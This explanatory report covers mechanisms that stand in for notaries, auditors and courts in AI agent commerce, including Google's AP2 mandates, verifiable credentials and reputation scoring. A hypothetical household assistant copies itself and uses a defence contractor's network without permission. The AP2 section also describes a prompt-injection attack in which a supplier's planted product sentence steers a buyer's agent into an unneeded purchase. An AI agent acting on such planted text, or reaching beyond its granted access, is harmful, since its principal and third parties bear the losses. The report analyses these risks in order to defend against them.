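# Substitutes for courts, auditors and notaries in AI agent systems: reputation, consensus, cryptographic proofs and verifier agents

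## What do notaries, auditors and courts do, and why look for substitutes?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for someone over several steps, such as searching, buying, writing code or sending messages. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Most companies first used agents internally, where one organisation controls every part of the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents that now deal with other organisations' agents, sometimes with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs both sides.

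People who trade with strangers rely on notaries, auditors and courts. Agents often make deals too small and too fast for any of these institutions, so researchers and companies have proposed four kinds of software mechanism to do part of the institutions' work: reputation records, agreement among several agents, cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as promised, and agents that check other agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research programme with nearly £50m of public money, includes an arena in which agents will trade and pay one another.

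### Three functions

A notary checks the parties' identities, watches them sign and keeps a dated record of what they agreed, so that neither can later deny the deal or change its terms. The notary does not make sure that they keep the agreement, but the record is still useful. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) notes that notaries were widely used in the Middle Ages for apprenticeships, land sales and partnerships, although they had no power to enforce these contracts.

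An auditor checks a claim independently of whoever made it. For example, when a company states how much stock it holds, the auditor goes to the warehouse and counts the stock, usually just a sample. The auditor then gives an opinion on the claim, but the opinion does not itself transfer any money.

A court decides a dispute and enforces the result. If the loser refuses to pay, officers can seize property. Deciding and enforcing are separate powers. This is easy to overlook when the state supplies both, but a software system can have one without the other.

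### A ten-dollar deal

Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 documents sorted into categories. The buyer's agent agrees to pay a supplier's agent $10 for the batch, on the condition that the supplier uses a particular language model. Running that model costs the supplier $9, leaving a profit of $1. Secretly using a model that costs only $5 to run would raise the profit to $5, so the supplier would gain $4 by cheating. Either way, the buyer receives a file of 1,000 labels, and the file may not show which model produced them.

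The buyer has four questions:

1. Whose agent is this?
2. Did it run the named model?
3. Are the labels right?
4. What happens if they are not?

Notaries check the identity of the parties, auditors check whether the supplier used the named model and whether the labels are correct, and courts decide the consequences. The model and the labels need separate checks because the named model can mislabel a document and the cheap one can label it correctly. The buyer could check which model was used by running the named model on the same documents, but at the supplier's costs that would take another $9, nearly the price of the job.

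### Why the existing institutions fit badly

Notaries, auditors and courts remain available for large enough deals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an agent that buys market data for a startup company and never receives it; the agent could sue, or at least demand a refund. Nobody sues over $10, because an hour of a lawyer's or an auditor's time costs more than the entire transaction. The supplier's principal knows this, so a threat of legal action is not credible. A supplier that cheats 100,000 buyers in this way gains an extra $400,000, while no single buyer has lost enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

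The speed of AI agents makes the problem worse. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans will often be unable to supervise them in real time, and concludes that safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Courts, however, answer questions about agents' conduct slowly and after the fact, if at all, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for agents.

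It can also be unclear whom to sue, because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets its assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, federal officers come to the door because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Each step in this scenario needs only abilities that software has by nature.

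Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A principal who stays hidden can exploit this. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the case of someone who sends an agent into risky deals and backs out of those that go badly. Even a buyer who learns the principal's name may have to pursue a $10 claim in a foreign court if the principal lives abroad.

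Suing an AI agent is not currently a workable remedy. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that no comparable system exists for agents. An agent also has no assets of its own for a court to seize. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty with making a registered human liable for everything the agent does, too, because the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and principals are giving agents increasingly general instructions.

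Law still matters for agents, but for very small deals between strangers the legal remedy is mostly theoretical. Anything that keeps the supplier honest in these deals has to cost only cents and work even when nobody knows whom to sue.

### A judge without police

Merchants faced a version of this problem long before software. A trader could sell poor goods at a fair, leave before the buyer noticed and never come back. Milgrom and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether a judge with no power to enforce rulings could keep such traders honest. They drew on the fairs of Champagne and the medieval "law merchant", a set of commercial rules that private judges applied.

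In the model, two traders who deal honestly each gain 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains a larger amount, α, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, neither gains anything. No two traders ever meet twice, and no trader knows anything about a partner's past. Under those conditions everyone cheats, because cheating never has a consequence. Full information about everybody's conduct would restore honesty, since each cheat's next partner could punish him on the victim's behalf, but collecting it from all of a trader's earlier partners would be very expensive. The judge supplies just enough of it, in six steps:

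1. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated trader can appeal to the judge, at his own expense, but only if he made the query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can compel him.
6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment in a permanent record.

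The rule in step 3 gives traders a selfish reason to pay for checking a stranger's record. Checking mainly benefits other people, by deterring cheats in general, so without the rule traders would be inclined to skip it and save the fee. Under the rule, a trader who skips the check loses the right to complain, so his partner can cheat him safely. Traders who do check refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat who ignores the judge loses all his future trade. He therefore pays the fine if that trade is worth more to him than the fine.

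Milgrom and colleagues reduce this to one condition:

(1 − Q) · δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of (α − 1) and f(C)

Q is the query fee, C is the cost of an appeal, and f(J) is what it costs the loser to pay a judgment of size J. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a trader gives to the next deal compared with today's. The right side requires the judgment to wipe out the gain from cheating and repay the victim for the trouble of appealing. The left side requires it not to exceed the value of continued trade, because otherwise the cheat will leave. In the labelling deal, a judgment would have to cost the supplier at least $4. Checking whether the supplier's future sales are worth that much is a reputation calculation.

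The condition is easier to meet than it looks. In one worked example, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a query costs a third of an honest trader's profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade still continues if traders value the next deal at 90% of the present one.

The system needs a stable identity for each trader. An unpaid judgment is attached to a name, so it has no effect on someone who can return under another. Exclusion must also hurt the trader. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only one trading centre, and note that merchants could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with their rights intact.

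The judge must also be honest. In the model, extortion fails if traders expect that paying one bribe will bring endless further demands. They refuse to pay, and a judge who threatens to blacken an honest trader's record only loses fees. It is harder, in the model, to stop a judge from taking money to hide a genuine unpaid judgment.

The model also assumes that the judge always finds out correctly who cheated, for a fixed cost. This may be the most troublesome assumption for AI agents. It is roughly plausible for a bale of cloth, but finding out who cheated is most of the problem when the goods are 1,000 labels from an AI model that ran on somebody else's computer.

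The history is also in dispute. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) concludes from the records that public authorities enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s. By the 1220s the wardens held court throughout each fair and registered merchants' contracts, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. The 1990 paper by Milgrom and colleagues mentions that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating, but its model leaves this out. The paper is therefore good evidence that a judge without police can sustain honest trade on its stated assumptions, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that this ever happened.

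They argue that state courts eventually took over because a court that can seize property spares traders from paying for a query before every deal, a saving that became large as trade grew. For software agents, costs favor queries over courts, because looking up a record can cost next to nothing while suing an unknown party abroad is as expensive as ever.

### The basic tools

Most of the proposed substitutes use the same few pieces of technology.

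A **digital signature** is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. It ties a message to that key. If the supplier's agent signs an offer to label 1,000 documents with the named model for $10, the key holder cannot credibly deny the offer later without claiming that someone stole the key. The signature alone does not show who the key holder is.

A **commitment** is a short fingerprint of some data, which engineers call a hash. Changing a single letter in one document changes the fingerprint. The buyer can publish a fingerprint of the 1,000 documents before work starts, and the supplier can publish a fingerprint of the labels on delivery. Neither has to publish the files. If the two later disagree, anyone who sees the files can use the fingerprints to check whether they are the originals.

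A **ledger** is a shared record that lets people add entries but not remove them. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single owner can rewrite it. A commitment on a ledger has a date and a fixed place in the order of events.

A **smart contract** is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by its own rules. The buyer's agent could pay the $10 into one, which would pay the supplier if the labels were accepted and refund the buyer if not. The supplier could add a deposit, which it would lose if found to have cheated. But the program can read only data on its blockchain, so it cannot determine whether a label is correct. It needs an **oracle**, a mechanism that supplies it with facts about the outside world.

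In a **Sybil attack**, one party uses easily created identities to pose as many. A supplier with a bad record can start over with a new account. It can also open fifty more and pose as fifty satisfied customers, or as all the supposedly independent checkers who vote on its work.

### Which tool for which function

| Function | What the buyer wants to know | Proposed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notary | Whose agent is this, and what did we agree? | Signatures linked to a known principal; commitments; ledger entries |
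| Auditor | Did it run the named model? Are the labels right? | Proofs of computation; secure hardware; agreement among several agents; verifier agents |
| Court: deciding | Who is in the right? | An oracle, such as a panel of agents or people |
| Court: enforcing | What happens if the supplier cheated? | Payment held in a smart contract; deposits; reputation records |

The auditor's row lists the most substitutes because they establish different things. A **proof of computation** is a short certificate that a stated program, run on stated inputs, gave a stated output. **Secure hardware**, a processor area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner, can sign a statement to similar effect. Both address whether the supplier ran the named model, but neither shows whether the model labelled the documents correctly. It may, for example, have labelled an invoice "contract".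 To check the labels, the buyer could have several agents label the same documents and accept a label when enough of them agree (a **consensus** rule), or pay a **verifier agent**, an AI agent that checks another's work.

Reputation is in the enforcement row because, like the judge's record, it works through the loss of future business. A deposit works even if the supplier does not want to come back, but the supplier has to put up the money before the work begins.

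## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what was agreed?

A software notary for the labelling deal would have to show that a real principal stands behind each agent and that both sides agreed to the same terms. One detailed design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's rules for purchases by AI agents, announced in September 2025. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that a working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa would review AP2 and develop it further. Version 0.2, the current text, is therefore a draft for that group, not a finished FIDO standard.

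### A purchase under AP2

AP2 authorises purchases through signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one specific order.

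A buyer who is at the screen can approve the closed mandates in person. That would defeat the purpose for someone who wants an agent to make hundreds of $10 deals, so AP2 also has a procedure for absent buyers. Applied to the labelling deal, the procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* runs as follows:

1. The buyer's agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the acceptable suppliers and services, and the other caps the price at $10. Both name the agent's own key, so that no other software can use them, and both can carry an expiry time.
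2. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the buyer. This is a screen that runs on conventional code, with no language model involved. The buyer confirms, perhaps with a face scan, and the surface signs the mandates. The buyer can then leave.
3. The agent negotiates with the supplier's agent, and the supplier signs the final order: 1,000 documents, the named model, $10.
4. The buyer's agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Each contains a fingerprint of the supplier's signed order, so neither works for a different order.
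5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the payment with the buyer's limits. The card network may check them too. The provider then releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The supplier checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets every limit in the open checkout mandate. If the supplier's software does not recognise a limit, the check fails.
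7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order, and collects the money.
8. The processor and the supplier each return a signed receipt containing a fingerprint of the mandate they accepted.

Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues and checkouts alongside AP2, the supplier signs the terms first, and the buyer's side then signs both the terms and the supplier's signature. This prevents the supplier from raising the price afterwards and the buyer from claiming to have approved a different order.

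Together, the mandates and receipts substitute for much of a notary's work. In a dispute, anyone who has them can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the order, the approval and the payment belong together. AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep these files or how an outsider obtains them, so a careful buyer's agent would store its own copies.

The receipt shows only that the supplier accepted the order, not that the labels arrived. But AP2 leaves the contents of the order open, so the supplier could include the model's name and a fingerprint of the 1,000 documents. The buyer would then have a signed promise to show whoever later judges the work.

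AP2 also helps the supplier more than the buyer, because it is mainly a way to check whether the buyer authorised the purchase. A buyer who wants to check the supplier's agent gets less help. An open checkout mandate identifies an acceptable supplier by an ID, a name and sometimes a website, but AP2 leaves the vetting of agents to other protocols.

### Self-descriptions and credentials

One of the protocols AP2 can extend is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes an AgentCard, a file that lists its name, provider, skills and contact details. The supplier's card could state that the agent belongs to Acme Labelling and uses the named model. The card helps buyers find a supplier, but it proves nothing by itself because the supplier wrote it. A signature on the card would show which key approved the description, but the description could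 still be false.

A verifiable credential adds a third party, the issuer, who signs a statement. The holder presents the statement, and the verifier checks the signature without contacting the issuer. For example, Acme's bank could issue a credential stating that a certain key belongs to Acme's agent. The agent would present it to the buyer's agent, which would verify it. A thief who copied the credential could not use it without the agent's secret key, because the verifier asks the holder to sign something new with that key.

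Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, gives a sample credential from MolTrust, the agent identity system that his company runs. In it, a bank allows an agent to place orders with one shop but not to access the shop's administration pages. The agent may act at most 20 times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time, and may not pass on its authority. The credential expires after three months and contains an address where verifiers can check whether the bank has revoked it.

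Revocation cancels a credential that cannot safely be left to expire, such as one whose key has been stolen. The verifier has to look up whether a credential has been revoked, and it needs a policy for when the lookup fails. MolTrust's system refuses the credential in that case. Otherwise a thief could block the lookup and keep using a revoked credential, but refusing also means that a registry outage stops honest trade. Short lifetimes reduce the dependence on lookups. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour.

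### Passing authority down a chain

Agents also hire other agents. Suppose the buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $50 with any of three suppliers by Friday. That agent hands the labelling job to a second agent, with authority to spend $10 with one supplier by tonight. The supplier should be able to trace the second agent's authority back to the buyer.

Each link in such a chain is a signed credential that names the key of the next agent. The supplier starts with the buyer's credential and checks, link by link, that the right key signed and that the new limits fall within the old ones. The second agent cannot grant itself $20, because it received a limit of $10. Kroehl's system applies the same rule, so each link can only narrow the authority. AP2 has a shorter chain, from the buyer to one agent, and its current version does not cover delegation between agents.

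The rule limits each credential but not their combined total. The first agent could give ten others credentials to spend $50 each. None of these exceeds the original limit, but together they authorise $500. A supplier who checks one chain finds nothing wrong, because the total depends on deals the supplier doesn't know about.

AP2 faces the same difficulty when a single agent shows one open mandate to several sellers. It forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the previous seller has rejected it, and calls for conventional code, not the language model, to enforce this. Wallets, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Someone has to keep a running total, and EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed shared "Intent Services" for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. The proposal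 is still a draft and was open for public comment until 30 September 2026.

### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

A valid signature shows that a text was signed with a particular key, but not whether the agent, its owner or a thief used the key, unless secure hardware attests to the software. It also doesn't show that the owner understood the text. Under AP2, the buyer's agent drafts the mandates, so a mandate can contain a misunderstanding before anyone signs it, and the buyer has to notice it on the screen. Someone who approves thirty mandates a day will probably not read them all.

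AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign for the buyer with the company's own key, after obtaining the buyer's consent on its own screen. The supplier then has to rely on the company's word that the buyer agreed.

A valid signature does not show that the supplier did what it promised. If the supplier signs an order for the named model and secretly runs the cheap one, the signature is still valid, but it helps the buyer only once someone has established which model ran.

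The agent may also have read something that changed its decision. Suppose the supplier sells the $10 job and a $15 version that recognises handwriting. The buyer is not sure which one it needs, so the open mandates allow either, up to $15. All 1,000 documents are typed, but the supplier adds a sentence to the description of the $15 version: "Business archives often contain handwritten notes that standard labelling misses." The agent, which has not opened every document, decides that the $15 version is safer and buys it.

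The supplier and the service are on the list, the price is within the limit, and all the signatures are real, but the buyer has still wasted $5. Worse, if the buyer complains, the records support the supplier because they show an authorised purchase at an agreed price.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports attacks of this kind on AP2. One added sentence can change what an agent buys, even if it gives no instruction and contradicts nothing the user asked for. Filters that look for suspicious commands therefore have little to detect. Susceptibility varied between models, and the paper concludes that developers can probably train agents to resist. It describes AP2's older set of three mandates, but the weakness does not depend on them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 0.2 and also concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase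 reflects what the user wanted if someone manipulated what the agent read beforehand.

AP2's designers expected some of this. They assumed that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (planting text to steer an agent) and treated every agent as a potential attacker, so the defence is to limit the damage. In the example, the buyer could not have lost more than $15, and a mandate for only the $10 version would have stopped the attack. But a mandate that narrow leaves the agent nothing to decide. The more a buyer leaves to the agent's judgement, the more room others have to influence that judgement, with or without signatures.

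Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that portable evidence of what users approved will improve dispute handling. He is promoting his own organisation's work, but the claim is plausible when a buyer denies authorising a purchase. It is much weaker when a buyer authorised the agent but regrets what it chose. AP2 provides evidence for such a dispute but does not determine who bears the loss.

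### Who vouches for the key?

A signature is of little use to a verifier who does not know whose key made it. The chain of credentials has to end with a party the verifier already trusts, whom engineers call the root of trust. There are four main candidates.

**Domain names** are the cheapest option. The supplier's agent can show that it controls a web address because a certificate authority has checked this. But an ordinary certificate doesn't identify who controls the address, and a domain costs only a few dollars a year, so a supplier with a bad reputation can buy a new one. European law provides for a stricter website certificate that also identifies the legal entity, and AP2 refers to it for companies that initiate payments from bank accounts.

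**Payment networks** have an advantage because banks already have to identify their customers. They can also block a card and often reverse a payment, which matters more to a cheated buyer than knowing the other party's name. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a framework in which a signed record links the consumer's identity, instructions and purchase, and merchants and card issuers can consult it. The drawback is that users depend on a few companies that can exclude people and that earn money from the system they are designing. Fixed card fees are also too high for a ten-cent payment, though tolerable on a $10 one.

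**Government identity** is the best way to trace an agent to a person whom a court can reach. AP2's design could use the credential format of digital driving licences instead of its own. However, a supplier may be unable to check a licence from another country, and companies need a different register. People can also lend or sell their identities, in which case the record identifies the wrong person.

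**Blockchains** let anyone create a key and register it without a gatekeeper's approval, as in ERC-8004, a set of registries for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The ledger shows when the key appeared and what it has signed since, but nothing about its owner, and a new key costs almost nothing. A blockchain system can also still depend on a central institution. Kroehl presents MolTrust, which anchors its records on a blockchain, as a system in which any party can check the evidence for itself, but acknowledges that one organisation runs the registry.

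The right choice depends on what the verifier would do with the answer. Someone who might sue needs a legal identity, while someone who wants a refund is better off with a payment network. A buyer who only wants to look up the supplier's record can use any key, as long as the supplier would be worse off starting again under a new key than keeping the old one. For the labelling deal, a payment network is probably the most practical of the four, because it can return the $10 without anyone going to court.

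### Should every agent lead back to a person?

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that identifying agents is useful beyond payments. When a system causes an incident, it may be unclear whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut it down. They propose giving each running instance, such as a single chat session, an ID with information for those who deal with it. In the hypothetical home network that Arbel and colleagues describe, for example, the owner's name alone would not have shown which copy of the assistant acted.

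*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person, from an agent ID, which identifies the agent itself. Certification provides claims about the agent's properties or behaviour. A supplier's agent could therefore carry an ID and a safety certificate without every customer learning who owns it.

The argument for going further and requiring the link is that a principal who expects to be found has a reason to supervise the agent and cannot easily disown deals that go badly. Soffio (2026), in *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, argues that AP2 leaves open the critical question of how to verify the real identities behind agents. He works for Prove, which sells identity verification, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but the gap he describes is real.

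Knowing a supplier's legal name does little to deter cheating on very small deals, because they are still not worth suing over, but it could help an authority act against a supplier that had cheated many buyers. An agent with a known owner can also fall for a misleading product description as easily as one with an anonymous owner.

The loss of privacy, by contrast, occurs in every deal. If an agent shows the same personal identity everywhere, sellers can combine their records and learn which medical test, legal advice or political book its owner bought. People without accepted documents could not use agents at all. A ledger that nobody can erase would make mistakes and leaks permanent. Kroehl proposes recording only digital fingerprints made with a secret key, so that nothing on the ledger would lead back to the person once the personal data and the key were erased.

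Other techniques reduce what the parties reveal. AP2 uses selective disclosure, in which the mandate contains fingerprints of certain details and the agent reveals only the details a verifier needs. If the buyer has approved three suppliers, each supplier can confirm that it is on the list without seeing the other two. AP2 mixes random data into each fingerprint so that a supplier can't identify the others by fingerprinting every competitor's name and looking for matches.

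A bank could go further and certify that an agent belongs to an identified customer, but disclose the customer's name only under a court order. This keeps the name from sellers, but the bank still knows it, and anyone who hacks the bank or can compel it to disclose the name could get it too. The agent could also use a different pseudonym with each seller, so that sellers cannot combine their records. But if a supplier's agent did the same with each buyer, new buyers could not link it to its bad record.

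Identification requirements could rise with the stakes. Chan, Kolt and colleagues consider IDs most warranted where a system could have a large impact, and give financial transactions as an example. But financial transactions include both $10 labelling jobs and million-dollar transfers. For the labelling job, a lasting pseudonym and a payment that the buyer can reverse would give most of the protection with much less loss of privacy. The case for a verified legal identity is stronger for the million-dollar transfer, where somebody might go to court.

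## When does a reputation keep an agent honest?

A lasting pseudonym lets buyers look up a supplier's past conduct. This deters cheating only if the supplier would lose more from a damaged record than it would gain by cheating.

### What future jobs are worth

Suppose honest work earns the supplier h per job. Cheating earns c once, after which every buyer hears about it and nobody hires the supplier again. With d as the discount factor from the model of the medieval judge, the next job counts for d times the present one, the job after that for d² times, and so on. A career of honest work is then worth

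h + dh + d²h + … = h / (1 − d)

Honesty pays when this is at least c, in other words when

d ≥ 1 − h/c

In the labelling deal, h is $1 and c is $5, so d has to be at least 0.8. If d is 0.9, honest work is worth $10 and the supplier should stay honest, but if d is 0.7, it is worth only $3.33 and the supplier should take the $5.

For software that finishes a job every few minutes, interest hardly matters, so d is mostly the probability that another job will come. A d of 0.8 means the supplier expects five jobs in total, including this one. A supplier with steady trade passes easily, but one about to shut down fails, however good its record, because there is no next job.

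The formula also assumes that buyers always notice cheating. If they notice it only with probability q, honesty requires

q ≥ (1 − d)(c − h) / (dh)

Buyers would have to catch the supplier 44% of the time at d = 0.9, but only 4% of the time at d = 0.99, so a supplier with excellent prospects needs only occasional checks. However, a fraud that nobody discovers, such as a switch to the cheap model, doesn't damage the supplier's reputation.

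### Starting again under a new name

A cheat may also come back. Suppose it can return for the next job under a new name, at a cost of k. A supplier that cheats and returns every time earns c − dk per job, so honesty pays only if

k ≥ (c − h) / d

At d = 0.9, k, the cost of a new name, has to be at least $4.44 to keep an agent honest. A new blockchain key costs almost nothing, far below that minimum. If new names are free, no value of d is high enough, because an agent that cheats can take a new name and keep its future trade.

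Distrust of newcomers can deter agents from cheating and then changing names, just as a fee for new names can. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) shows this with a model in which players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

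In theory, such a society could trust newcomers completely if everyone agreed to stop cooperating for good as soon as anybody cheated, but one vandal or typing error would then end all cooperation. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by putting up with occasional cheating from established players until they are established too. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through this period again.

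Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one where newcomers give up some value to established players as dues. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or anyone could profit by cheating and starting again as a newcomer. Dues are the least wasteful way to create that gap. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the dues reduce the gains from full cooperation by about 5%, and honest newcomers bear that loss.

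In the labelling market, the dues could be a discount for the buyer. At d = 0.9, a new supplier would have to do its first job for $5.56 instead of $10. An honest supplier would lose $3.44 on that job and need four more to earn it back, so one that expected only three jobs would not enter the market. Spreading the discount over several jobs would not work, because a supplier could cheat on its first job for nearly the full price, then change names and do the same again.

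An entry fee has a similar drawback, because a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude a poor but honest participant. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person for each market. It uses a blind signature, which lets it certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees.

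Limiting the number of pseudonyms per market would suit AI agents if the limit applied to principals, since one principal can create any number of agents. The limit still depends on an intermediary that can recognise the same person twice, and a cheat who borrows other people's identities can get extra pseudonyms. Someone also has to decide whether a market covers all labelling jobs or a single website.

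### Turning a history into a score

The honesty condition assumes that one fraud ends all of an agent's trade. Real systems instead calculate a score, and buyers decide what score is good enough.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple method. With r good ratings and s bad ones, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This score estimates the probability that the next job will go well, for a buyer who starts with no information. A new supplier scores 0.5. After eight good ratings it scores 9/10, or 0.90, and one bad rating then lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82. But a supplier with 98 good ratings scores 0.99, and one bad rating lowers that only to 0.98. If buyers accept any score above 0.95, this supplier can cheat four times and still find work.

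One remedy is to give old ratings less weight. If the system multiplies all earlier ratings by 0.9 before adding each new one, a perfect record never counts for more than ten ratings. The highest possible score is then about 0.92, and one bad rating lowers it to 0.83. The supplier has more to lose from each fraud, but an honest supplier also suffers more from one unfair rating.

The beta score treats every rater alike, so fifty fake customers count as much as fifty real ones. EigenTrust takes account of who is doing the rating. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where some participants passed on fake files. It works as follows:

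1. Each participant subtracts its bad experiences with every other participant from its good ones. Negative results become zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that everyone hands out exactly one unit of trust.
3. The system gives all the initial trust to a few participants whom it already knows to be honest.
4. Participants pass their trust on to those they rate, in proportion to the ratings. A fixed share goes back to the trusted starting group.
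5. The system repeats step 4 until the numbers settle.

Each round computes t′ = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where t lists everyone's current trust, C is the table of ratings from step 2, p describes the starting group, and a is the share of trust that returns to that group.

Suppose one trusted buyer rates two suppliers equally, both suppliers rate the buyer, and a is 0.2. The scores settle at 0.56 for the buyer and 0.22 for each supplier. Fifty fake accounts that only rate one another would score zero, because no trust reaches them.

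A supplier that already has some trust can still inflate its score with a single fake account. If one of the two suppliers opens such an account, and the supplier and the account rate only each other, the trust they receive from others circulates between them. That supplier's score rises to 0.33, while its honest competitor's falls to 0.12.

### Can any score resist fake identities?

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, a network could require every account to solve a hard puzzle, assuming that one computer can solve only one at a time. Someone with ten times the normal computing power could still pose as ten participants. Unless all accounts had to solve their puzzles at the same time, an ordinary computer could solve them one by one and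 pose as any number of participants.

Fake identities are hard to prevent, so Cheng and Friedman asked which scoring rules would make them useless. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), they proved that no rule based only on the pattern of ratings can do this, unless it ignores the ratings altogether. A cheat can create a fake account for every participant and copy all the ratings between them. The copy of the best-rated supplier then scores as well as the original, because both networks have the same pattern of ratings.

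A reputation rule can resist fake accounts if it measures trust from a particular participant's point of view. One such rule treats ratings as pipes of different widths and scores a supplier by how much water could flow to it from the buyer. If honest participants' ratings let five units through to a supplier, fake accounts rated only by that supplier and each other can't receive more than five each, however many the supplier creates. EigenTrust's trusted starting group is not enough alone, because trust can circulate among accounts and the algorithm counts it again each time.

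Here too, the protection puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An honest supplier gets no score if nobody in the buyer's network has rated it. Two buyers may also see different scores for the same supplier, so the supplier has no single score to advertise.

### What human markets show

Reputation affects human buyers, but the effect was modest in the best experiment. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with a dealer in old postcards who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and terms.

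The dealer sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new ones. After allowing for unsold lots and excluding two pairs with a pricing mistake, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 20%. Some of the premium may come from people who had bought from the dealer before, since they bid more often on the lots under his own name.

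An 8.1% premium would not keep the labelling supplier honest if new names were free. With a good record, it could charge $10.81 and earn $1.81 per honest job. If it cheated on every job and took a new name each time, it would lose the premium but earn $5 per job. Resnick and colleagues suggest that eBay may work partly because becoming a seller there takes time and skill, which deters many cheats. Setting up another software agent takes much less time and skill.

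They also gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and sold another 35 pairs. The bad ratings had no detectable effect, although the sample was small. They think the most likely reason is that buyers did not click through to the details. eBay otherwise showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, which was almost the same for both accounts in each pair. An AI agent could easily read every rating, so this weakness, at least, should be easier to fix.

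The ratings may be too positive. An earlier study by Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time. This could be because nearly all sellers were good or because people held back complaints. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge people to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting some in return. One buyer was refunded more than he had paid and asked not to complain publicly.

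Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found clearer evidence in an online freelance market. Average public scores rose strongly over the years, by more than better work could explain. Employers were more candid when the platform asked for private feedback, which predicted a freelancer's future performance better than the public scores did. Software that only buys things has little reason to fear retaliation, but a supplier can still offer it a refund for a good rating.

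### When the seller is software

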